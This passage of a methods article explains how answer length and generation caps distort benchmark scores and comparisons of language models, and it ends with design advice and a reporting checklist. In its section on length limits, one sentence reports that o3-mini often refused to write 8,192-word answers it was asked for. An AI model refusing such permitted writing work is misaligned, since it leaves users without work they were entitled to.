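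*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026) provides a second piece of contrary evidence. It lists the average length and embedding diversity of answers on 15 tasks, and the two are barely related. Answers to GSM8K's arithmetic problems and TruthfulQA's trivia questions have nearly the same average length, but their diversity scores are 0.128 and 0.262. The rank correlation across the 15 tasks is about 0.15, though with so few tasks the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6.

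The paper concludes from this comparison that length does not explain why some models are more diverse than others. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because each figure is an average over 13 models, which removes the differences between them. Tasks also vary in how much freedom they allow, since most arithmetic problems have one answer and a few ways to reach it, while a story prompt can be answered in many ways.

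A comparison across tasks can be misleading. For example, suppose a terse model and a wordy model each do arithmetic and write stories.

| | Terse model | Wordy model | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 words, diversity 0.15 | 200 words, diversity 0.10 | 150 words, diversity 0.125 |
| Stories | 600 words, diversity 0.42 | 1,000 words, diversity 0.36 | 800 words, diversity 0.39 |

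On each task, the wordy model looks less diverse. But in the averages, longer answers look more diverse, because stories are both longer and more varied than arithmetic. A fair test would compare the 13 models' lengths and diversity scores on one task at a time.

The paper's embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, by default processes only the first 384 tokens of a text, or somewhat under 300 words of English. Answers averaged more than that on 7 of the 15 tasks, so much of the text on those tasks may not have affected the score.

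Even so, length is unlikely to account for the paper's main result. Average embedding diversity fell from 0.32 in the base model to about 0.12 in the two fully trained versions. In the averaging model described earlier, length alone would cause a fall of that size only if the trained versions' answers were about three and a half times as long as the base model's. They were probably not that much longer. If the base model tended to run on, its answers were the longer ones, and correcting for length could make the loss of diversity look greater.

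## How does length distort scores on tasks with a checkable answer?

Many benchmarks, such as those in mathematics, use a short program instead of a judge to compare the model's final answer with a key. A correct solution earns the same point at 50 words as at 5,000, so a judge's preference for length can't affect the score. Length still matters because a generation cap can stop a model before it reaches its final answer. Models also use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem, and generating more tokens takes more computation, so a higher score may come from more computation.

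### What a generation cap costs

A mathematics solution that is cut off before the final number usually scores zero. By contrast, when a cap of 2,048 tokens cut off about 16% of GPT-5.4 Mini's health essays, most of each truncated essay could still be measured.

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time when they finish. Their answer lengths are log-normal with a log standard deviation of 0.6, and their medians are 1,000 and 1,800 tokens. If $m$ is the median, $C$ the cap and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, the expected score is

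$$\text{score}=0.8\times\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(C/m)}{0.6}\right).$$

For the wordier model and a cap of 4,096, $\ln(4{,}096/1{,}800)$ is 0.82. Dividing by 0.6 gives 1.37, and $\Phi(1.37)$ is 0.915, so the cap cuts off 8.5% of answers and the score is 73%.

| Cap | Median 1,000: cut off | Median 1,000: score | Median 1,800: cut off | Median 1,800: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 11.6% | 70.7% | 41.5% | 46.8% |
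| 4,096 | 0.9% | 79.2% | 8.5% | 73.2% |
| 8,192 | 0.02% | 80.0% | 0.6% | 79.5% |

Under a 4,096-token cap, two equally accurate models score six points apart. Halving the cap widens the gap to 24 points, and doubling it nearly closes the gap.

This calculation assumes that being cut off is unrelated to difficulty, so the unfinished answers would also have been right 80% of the time. In practice, long answers often belong to hard problems. Suppose the wordier model would score 80% overall without a cap, but only 40% on the answers that the cap cuts off. The cap then lowers the score by 3.4 points instead of 6.8, to 76.6%. Excluding unfinished answers from the calculation gives 83.7%, which is too high because the model would score only 80% without a cap. If every unfinished answer were an endless loop, the cap would not lower the score at all.

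Testing a model with different token caps gives a rough check on the assumption that cut-off answers would have been as accurate as the rest. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school arithmetic problems in GSM8K at temperature 0. The score was 0.08% with a cap of 8 tokens, 51.6% with 256, 92.0% with 512 and 93.2% with 1,024. Raising the cap from 512 to 1,024 reduced the share of answers that hit the limit from 3.0% to 0.2%, so about 37 more answers finished. If those answers had been as accurate as the rest, about 34 would have been right, but the number of correct answers rose by only 15.

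The true accuracy of those 37 may be somewhat higher than 15 in 37, because some may already have counted as correct. With the 256-token cap, 51.6% of answers were marked correct although only 40.8% finished, so the model must sometimes have given its answer and kept writing. Even so, the assumption looks doubtful for this model.

Raising the cap further changed almost nothing. In a second sweep by Verma, the score was 93.25% with a cap of 1,024 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 4,096, while the average answer grew from 290 to 293 tokens. A high cap therefore adds few tokens when most answers end on their own.

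Reasoning models need a much higher token cap. With reasoning on and a cap of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all 256 on reasoning and scored 8.4%. In an earlier book, *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma warns that evaluators often copy a cap from a setup without reasoning, where it was more than enough.

Even a cap in the thousands can be far too low. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, with reasoning on, scored 26.2% on the 675 competition problems in OlympiadBench with a cap of 2,048 tokens and 55.4% with a cap of 8,192. The same paper lists a score of 68.4% for the model, next to an average length of 8,728 tokens across four benchmarks. An average that high is possible only with a cap above 8,192, and the higher cap probably explains most of the difference between 55.4% and 68.4%.

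A cap can also change which problems look hard. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of its answers to a binary addition task, depending on the input format. This happened most often at intermediate problem sizes, so in three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the problems grew. Excluding the unfinished answers would raise normalized accuracy at those sizes by up to 0.58. This is an upper estimate of how much the cap lowered accuracy, for the same reason that 83.7% was too high in the example above.

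### Wrong answers tend to be longer

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, April 2025) is the largest check of response length against correctness in early reasoning models. It retested about 30 open models, nearly all with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematics problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Each model took the AIME and AMC sets ten times with different random seeds and the others three times. Responses were capped at 32,768 tokens for most models and 4,096 for those built on Qwen2.5-Math.

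In a separate test, lowering the cap reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions, though the size of the loss varied by model and benchmark. A moderate loss could easily go unnoticed in a single run, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. Scores on the smaller benchmarks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, so random variation could hide even the six-point gap in the example above.

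Within nearly every model, wrong answers were longer than right ones. Errors were especially common above 10,000 tokens, and answers close to the token limit were almost always wrong. But the limit can't explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appeared among finished answers well below the limit. The pattern was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those fine-tuned on example solutions.

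Problem difficulty confounds the relationship between length and accuracy, because harder problems both lengthen answers and make errors more likely. Six models that Zeng and colleagues ran without an effective cap each used three to seven times as many tokens on AIME as on the easier MATH-500, and each was less accurate on AIME. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), two models' wrong answers on the MATH data set averaged more than 6,000 tokens and their right answers fewer than 3,000, but a comparison across problems doesn't show how much of that gap comes from difficulty.

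Comparing repeated answers to the same problem removes this confounder. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 150 problems from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and kept only the problems with both right and wrong answers. Wrong answers averaged 5,541 tokens longer than right ones in the smaller model and 5,910 in the larger. Answers stuck in endless loops could account for some of that gap. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) excluded unfinished reasoning and still found that, on mathematics benchmarks, the shortest of several answers to a question was right 2.2 to 15.7 points more often than a random one, and the longest 5.4 to 18.8 points less often.

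Difficulty therefore isn't the only cause. A model that takes a wrong turn may spend thousands of tokens checking and restarting. The pattern is also mostly limited to reasoning models. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) also compared answers to the same question. It found that right and wrong answers from non-reasoning models differed little in length, except for Llama-3.1-8B.

*MolecularIQ* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, also found that failed answers were substantially longer than successful ones across the ten best models. That comparison mixes questions of different difficulty, so it is weaker evidence about the cause than the comparisons between answers to the same question.

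Cutting answers short can make them less accurate. A cap interrupts all the long attempts, including those that would have succeeded, whereas picking the shortest of several finished answers selects attempts that went smoothly. The 2,048-token cap more than halved Qwen3-4B's score on OlympiadBench, to 26.2%. Zeng and colleagues also trained a version of the model to reason more briefly. It scored 56.1% with an average of 1,952 tokens, slightly fewer than the capped model used.

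### Why the pattern can reverse between models

When a model writes a longer answer than it usually does, it is often struggling with the problem. But a model that writes longer answers on average may be better at solving problems. Training can teach a model to work through more steps and check them, which raises both its average length and its accuracy. Even then, its wrong answers can be longer than its right ones.

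OpenThinker-7B is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after further training on DeepSeek-R1's written-out reasoning. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' retests, it scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, against 12.3% for the model it started from, and 88.3% against 77.1% on MATH-500. Switching reasoning on can have a similar effect without new training. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 1,943 tokens and 53.0% accuracy with reasoning off, and 8,728 tokens and 77.1% with it on.

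*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a much larger model. The model's Speciale version beat Gemini 3.0 Pro on several benchmarks by reasoning for longer, but used tokens much less efficiently. DeepSeek trained the ordinary version under stricter token limits to reduce cost and delay.

However, models that write more are not always more accurate. On the basic math problems in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4 scored 78.9% with an average of 379 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning used 16 times as many tokens and scored 72.2%, and capping it at 1,024 tokens lowered its score to 53.5%. Extra reasoning seems to help most when a problem needs many steps, so the relation between response length and score across models depends partly on the benchmark.

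### Comparing models at equal token budgets

One way to account for unequal token use is to compare models under the same token cap and repeat the comparison at several caps. Zeng and colleagues did this with six models on 1,288 mathematics problems. They first allowed up to 256,000 tokens, which was effectively no limit, then rescored the same answers under lower caps, counting any answer above the cap as wrong. Because they reused the same answers, random differences between runs could not affect comparisons between caps. The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the models.

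| Model | Mean tokens without cap | No effective cap | 32K cap | 16K cap | 8K cap | 2K cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 92.2 | 80.0 | 55.9 | 38.5 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,844 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 8,619 | 89.4 | 88.0 | 77.3 | 60.2 | 27.7 |

Qwen-3.6-Plus comes first without a cap on response length, though its lead over Gemini 3 Flash is only about ten problems and could be chance. With an 8K-token cap, it trails Gemini by 35 points. With a 2K cap, it is last of the six models, and Step-Flash moves from last to first with 40.9%. Step-Flash writes relatively short answers to the easier problems, which are almost the only ones any of the models can finish in 2,000 tokens.

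Rescoring old answers puts wordy models at a disadvantage, because they wrote those answers without being told of a limit. Qwen-3.6-Plus might well do better than 38.5% if it were told to finish within 8,000 tokens. The table shows what happens when an evaluator or a customer sets a cap without telling the model.

A model can score lower with reasoning than without it when its token budget is small. According to the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), Skywork-R1V3 scored 68.9% with reasoning off on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images. With reasoning on, it scored 61.6% on a budget of 1,024 tokens, 72.3% on 4,096 and 76.0% on about 16,000.

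When rankings change with the token cap, the models may differ in ability or only in how often they finish. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models at seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B led with a cap of 256. With a cap of 4,096, gpt-oss-20b led, including on the 1,264 problems that all four models finished. On MATH-500 with the 4,096-token cap, gpt-oss-20b led on the full set, but Qwen3-32B led on the problems that all four finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that gpt-oss-20b led on the full set because it finished more often. They are probably right, but problems that every model can finish are easier than average, so the smaller set can't show which model is better on the hard ones.

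Their claim that a higher token cap makes models overthink is less convincing. They found 1,193 cases in which a model's finished answer was right under one cap and wrong under a higher one. But the cap is not part of the prompt, so at temperature 0 an answer that finishes within 512 tokens should be the same with a cap of 4,096. Small numerical differences between runs are a more likely cause, especially since Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the most cases, ran on three different companies' servers. Verma used a single setup and saw only 7 of 1,319 final answers change between caps of 1,024 and 4,096.

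Another approach is to let each model finish and plot its accuracy against the tokens it used. A model is on the frontier if no other model achieves higher accuracy with fewer tokens. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) does this for hard research-style problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 3 problems with an average of 22,200 tokens per attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 with 31,400 at one of its higher settings. Both are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 80,300 tokens, and its tokens per solved problem imply that it also solved 3. Its average is 3.6 times Gemini's, a gap far too large to be explained by differences between tokenizers. With so few solved problems, though, the accuracies are uncertain.

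A comparison at similar average length can still be unfair if the models have different token caps. Zeng and colleagues report that their trained Qwen3-8B beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at a similar average length. On OlympiadBench, it scored 58.5% with an average of 1,466 tokens, and Gemini scored 40.1% with 1,771. But the Qwen model could use up to 8,192 tokens on a hard problem, while the researchers prompted Gemini to think for at most 2,048. When they gave Gemini an 8K budget too, it averaged 3,358 tokens and scored 79.0%.

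## How should a comparison be designed so that length does not mislead?

Testing which of two models is better as shipped requires a different experiment from testing which is better at equal length. The first comparison matters to a company choosing an assistant, and the second to a researcher testing a new training method.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) came close to asking both questions of the same 20 models. Each model read 10 to 12 documents about a fictional military crisis and wrote a planning brief, which an LLM judge checked against a list of expert requirements. One version of the prompt set a limit of 3,000 words, and the researchers discarded any text beyond it; the other set no limit. Removing the limit changed the scores more than the ranking. GPT-6 Astra's average brief grew from 2,333 words to 7,084, and its score rose from 0.485 to 0.562 out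 of 1. Most models kept roughly the same rank, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.95. Claude Opus 5 moved from third to first, but the top three scores with the limit were within the margin of error of each other.

| | As shipped | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Each product's defaults, including its system prompt | The same for all models, where providers allow it |
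| Length | Left alone and recorded as a result | A target range, chosen in advance |
| Prompts | A sample of what users ask | Prompts that an answer of the target length can serve well |
| Scoring | By the users or people like them, with no adjustment | Only between answers of similar length |

A comparison of models "as shipped" also has to specify how each model was accessed, since ChatGPT's answers in Lipphardt and colleagues' test were about twice as long on the website as through the API.

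### Fixing the settings

For a comparison at equal length, every model should get the same prompts, system prompt and temperature. The generation cap should be high enough that almost no answer reaches it, and the software should record why each answer stopped. Length is better measured in words or characters of visible text, with formatting marks removed, than in tokens, and reasoning should be counted separately.

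Providers don't always let researchers choose the sampling settings. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects any setting for temperature or top-p. The paper ran its local models at a temperature of 0.7 but had to leave Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol at their providers' defaults. In such cases, researchers can only report which models ran at default settings. The paper also gave both commercial models an output budget of 24,000 tokens. Anthropic's limit covers reasoning as well as the answer, so a Claude model that reasons for longer has less room left to reply. Raising the limit until no answer reaches it solves this problem.

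### How many prompts, and how many answers to each

The highest average coefficient of variation in CASTILLO for repeated answers to a prompt is 45%. At that level, the mean of ten answers has a standard error of 45% / √10, or 14%. The difference between two models with this much variation has a standard error of about 20%, so one could appear to write 40% more than the other by chance. Reducing the standard error of one model's mean to 5% would take 81 answers to the prompt.

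Few studies need that much precision on a single prompt. For the average gap over $P$ prompts, with $k$ answers per model to each prompt, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+2\sigma^2/k}{P}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of repeated answers and $\tau$ is how much the true gap varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose answers average 500 words, $\sigma$ is 225 (45% of 500), $\tau$ is 150, and the researcher can afford 1,000 answers from each model.

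| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 18 words |
| 500 | 2 | 12 words |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11 words |

Adding prompts usually improves a comparison more than collecting more answers per prompt. For the same total number of answers, collecting two per prompt is almost as precise as collecting one, and it lets the researcher measure how much answers vary when a prompt is repeated. Ten or more per prompt make sense when the study is about how much answers to individual prompts vary.

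The bootstrap gives a margin of error without a formula. The researcher draws prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then recalculates the result using all the answers to each prompt drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The researcher should draw prompts rather than individual answers, because ten answers to one prompt contain much less information than one answer to each of ten prompts. In the first row of the table, treating the answers as independent would give a standard error of 11 words instead of 18.

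Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues average the briefs within each scenario and then bootstrap over scenarios. Each model wrote at least 30 briefs, but there are only ten scenarios, so the scores have margins of about ±0.08. A claim about model families also requires resampling the models, because the models tested are themselves a sample. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, resample providers, then models within each provider, then tasks within each model.

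### Asking every model for the same length

A length instruction seems the simplest way to equalize length, but models follow it poorly. For *LIFEBench* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave 26 models 360 tasks in English and Chinese, with ten requested lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). They measured the deviation as

$$\frac{\text{actual length}-\text{requested length}}{\text{requested length}}.$$

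The table gives the average size of the deviation, in either direction, when the prompt asked for an exact length.

| Requested words | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5% | 6% | 13% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18% | 9% | 21% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 40% | 44% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 20% | 43% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 24% | 77% | 108% |

At 512 words, o3-mini and Claude came close enough for most purposes, but a comparison between Claude and Gemini could still have been badly unequal. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to add a word count to their answers, the counts were typically too low when an answer overshot a short target and too high when it fell short of a long one. Researchers should therefore measure the text themselves and ignore the model's count.

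Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the problem remains. *MA-Bench* set a limit of 3,000 words. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded it in 50 briefs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash exceeded it every time and averaged 5,239 words. Gemma 4 31B averaged 1,663 words.

Upper limits are easier to obey but do little to equalize length, because any shorter answer complies. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) asked five open models from 2024 to answer questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit in under 50 words, with identical temperature, top-p and random seed. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 11.9 words, Falcon3-10B 15.1, Mistral-7B 27.3, Granite 3.1 8B 32.4 and Llama 3.1 8B 32.8. All five averages were well under the limit, but the longest was 2.8 times the shortest.

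The wording of the instruction matters too. Zhan and colleagues asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Eleven models hit the target 49.5% of the time when told to use exactly that many words, but only 28.9% when told to avoid any other number. When the instruction was "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs ranked in the opposite order from the plain instruction. A range was much easier to meet. Six models stayed within 8–12 words 89.4% of the time with a plain instruction.

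A length request can also have no effect. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) found that models often miss a requested word count when it is close to the length they would have written anyway. The best control is probably to ask every model for the same plainly worded range, then check how many answers fall within it.

### What a length limit does to the content

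A length limit changes the task because the model has to select what to include. In *MA-Bench*, removing the limit raised the average score by 0.098, and 18 of the 20 models improved. The limited version therefore partly tests how well a model selects what matters, which may not be what the researcher wants to measure.

Long target lengths can also cause failures. In *LIFEBench*, o3-mini followed length instructions best overall, but it often refused to write 8,192 words. Its average relevance score fell from 8.6 out of 10 at 4,096 words to 3.9 at 8,192, although the judge was told to ignore length.

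*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) made length part of the test by giving each AlpacaEval prompt a limit, the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. That answer was also the baseline, and any answer over the limit lost automatically. The last row of the table is calculated from the published figures.

| | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on ordinary AlpacaEval | 46.1% | 33.2% |
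| Win rate with length limits | 29.2% | 38.5% |
| Answers over the limit | 49.3% | 10.2% |
| Win rate among answers within the limit | 58% | 43% |

Llama overtook GPT-4 Turbo because it stayed within the length limit more often. Among responses within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo's won more often than Llama's, though the two models may have complied on different prompts. A length-limited test should report compliance and quality separately, because a single win rate combines them.

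Statistical adjustment does not remove the need to choose a length. In the same paper, one Llama 3 8B model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

### Shuffled answers as a baseline

Krishnappa and colleagues compared each model's answers with the replies people had posted, using several automatic similarity measures. To see how high unrelated text would score, they shuffled each model's answers so that each question was paired with the answer to a different one. The shuffled set contains the same answers, so its length distribution is identical. If the real answers score higher, overall length can't be the reason.

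This baseline showed that a high BERTScore can mean little. The models averaged between 85.3% and 86.6%, but shuffled answers averaged 84.3%. Cosine similarity between embeddings separated the two more clearly, averaging about 29% for the real answers and 4.7% for the shuffled ones.

The baseline tests whether a score reflects content, but it does not make two models comparable, because their answers can still differ in length. On the precision version of BERTScore, which measures how well a human reply covers the words of the model's answer, the largest gap between two models was 0.63 standard deviations. The ranking ran almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest. After a regression removed the effect of word count, the largest gap was 0.09. Because the regression pooled all five models, it would also have removed a real difference in quality that correlated with length.

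### Matching, bands and truncation

Researchers can also equalize length after the models have answered. Each method fails in its own way.

A matched comparison pairs each answer with one of similar length from the other model, for example by sampling ten answers per prompt from each model and choosing the two closest in length, one from each. The matched answers are often atypical. If one model averages 300 words and the other 450, a pair matched at 375 combines an unusually long answer from the first with an unusually short one from the second. When reasoning models work on hard problems, a model's longer attempts are more often wrong, so matching on total length could pair one model's less accurate attempts with the other's more accurate ones. Matching also drops every prompt for which the two models produced no answers of similar length.

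A researcher can keep all the pairs, sort them into bands by how much longer one answer is than the other, and calculate the win rate in each band. But pairs of nearly equal length tend to come from particular kinds of prompts, such as factual questions, so the bands may differ in subject as well as length. A wide band also leaves much of the length difference in place, and a narrow one may contain few pairs.

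Truncation cuts every text to the same number of words. This suits some measures of vocabulary, but a judge will see answers that break off, and the wordier model will lose its conclusions. Telling the models about the cut helps. *MA-Bench* did this and advised them to cover every section before adding depth, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still lost about 43% of its text on average.

Cutting long texts to a word limit also leaves differences in length among the texts below it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report that the rank correlation between a model's average length and its score was 0.70 without the limit and 0.26 with it. But the 0.26 figure uses lengths from before the cut. Capping the averages at 3,000 words, which is closer to what the judge saw, gives about 0.43. Twenty models are too few to measure either figure precisely, but the limit probably weakened the link between length and score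 less than 0.26 suggests.

### Equal length does not mean equal style

Even when answers match perfectly in length, they still differ in each model's habits of wording and formatting. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) to identify which model had written an answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

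| Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added instruction | 96.3% |
| One paragraph of at most 100 words | 93.0% |
| Plain text without formatting | 91.4% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed, words shuffled | 88.9% |

In the second row, the models' answers may still have differed in length below 100 words, as they did in *RECOM*. Truncation gives a stricter test. When the classifier saw only the first token of each answer, length could not help it, and it was still right about half the time. Models within a family are harder to tell apart, with an accuracy of 59.8% for four sizes of Qwen2.5.

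Even when responses are equally long, a judge can favor a model for its phrasing or bullet points. If style isn't part of the question, the researcher can ask every model for plain text, but that removes only the formatting and leaves the differences in phrasing.

### A worked comparison

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 400 prompts once, under the same settings and with a high length cap. A judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. B wins 232 comparisons, or 58%, with a bootstrap interval of 53–63%. This judge therefore prefers B when the models are compared as shipped. But B's answers are longer on most prompts, so the researcher sorts the pairs into length bands.

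| B's length relative to A's | Pairs | B wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.1 times | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| 1.1–1.5 times | 120 | 66 | 55% |
| 1.5–2 times | 120 | 74 | 62% |
| More than 2 times | 80 | 52 | 65% |

The 80 pairs in the first row are too few to show that the models are equally good and that length explains B's lead, because they give an interval of 39–61%, which includes the original 58%. Also, 60 of the 80 pairs are factual questions that both models usually get right, so B would have won about half of those at any length.

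The full set of 400 prompts has 100 factual questions, 40 of them in the other three bands. The remaining 300 prompts call for an explanation, and B won 184 of them (61%). The researcher reruns these 300 prompts, asking both models for 200–300 words. Nearly all the answers fall in that range, and the two models' average lengths are within ten words of each other. B now wins 153 of 300 (51%), with an interval of 45–57%.

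B as shipped is the better choice for readers who share the judge's tastes. At 200–300 words, the test showed no clear difference on explanatory prompts, and B's true win rate is unlikely to be above 57%. It is still unclear whether B's longer answers win because of useful detail or padding. To find out, people who know the subject would need to check what the extra text adds.

Suppose instead that B's answers had been at least 1.6 times as long as A's on every prompt. The first two bands would be empty, and B might win 62% of the pairs in the third and 66% in the fourth. These data would not show how B does at A's length. A regression would still produce a figure for equal length, but it would depend on the assumed shape of the curve. The researcher could report B's win rate as shipped but would have to collect new answers for anything more.

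The new answers require a choice of length, and which model does better at equal length may depend on that choice. Suppose B wins 43% of 400 comparisons when both models write 100–150 words (interval 38–48%) and 57% when both write 350–450 words (interval 52–62%). Then A is better at short answers and B at long ones.

### What to report

- The question (as shipped or at equal length) and any target length, chosen before seeing the scores.
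- The exact model versions, the route (website, app or API), the system prompt and the settings, including any that a provider did not allow the researcher to change.
- The number and kinds of prompts, and the number of answers to each.
- The generation cap and the share of each model's answers that reached it.
- The mean, median and 90th percentile of each model's answer length, in words or characters, with reasoning counted separately.
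- The raw score next to any adjusted one, with intervals from a bootstrap over prompts.
- The exact wording of any length instruction, and the share of answers that missed the target.
- The number of pairs in each length band, and the number that matching discarded.
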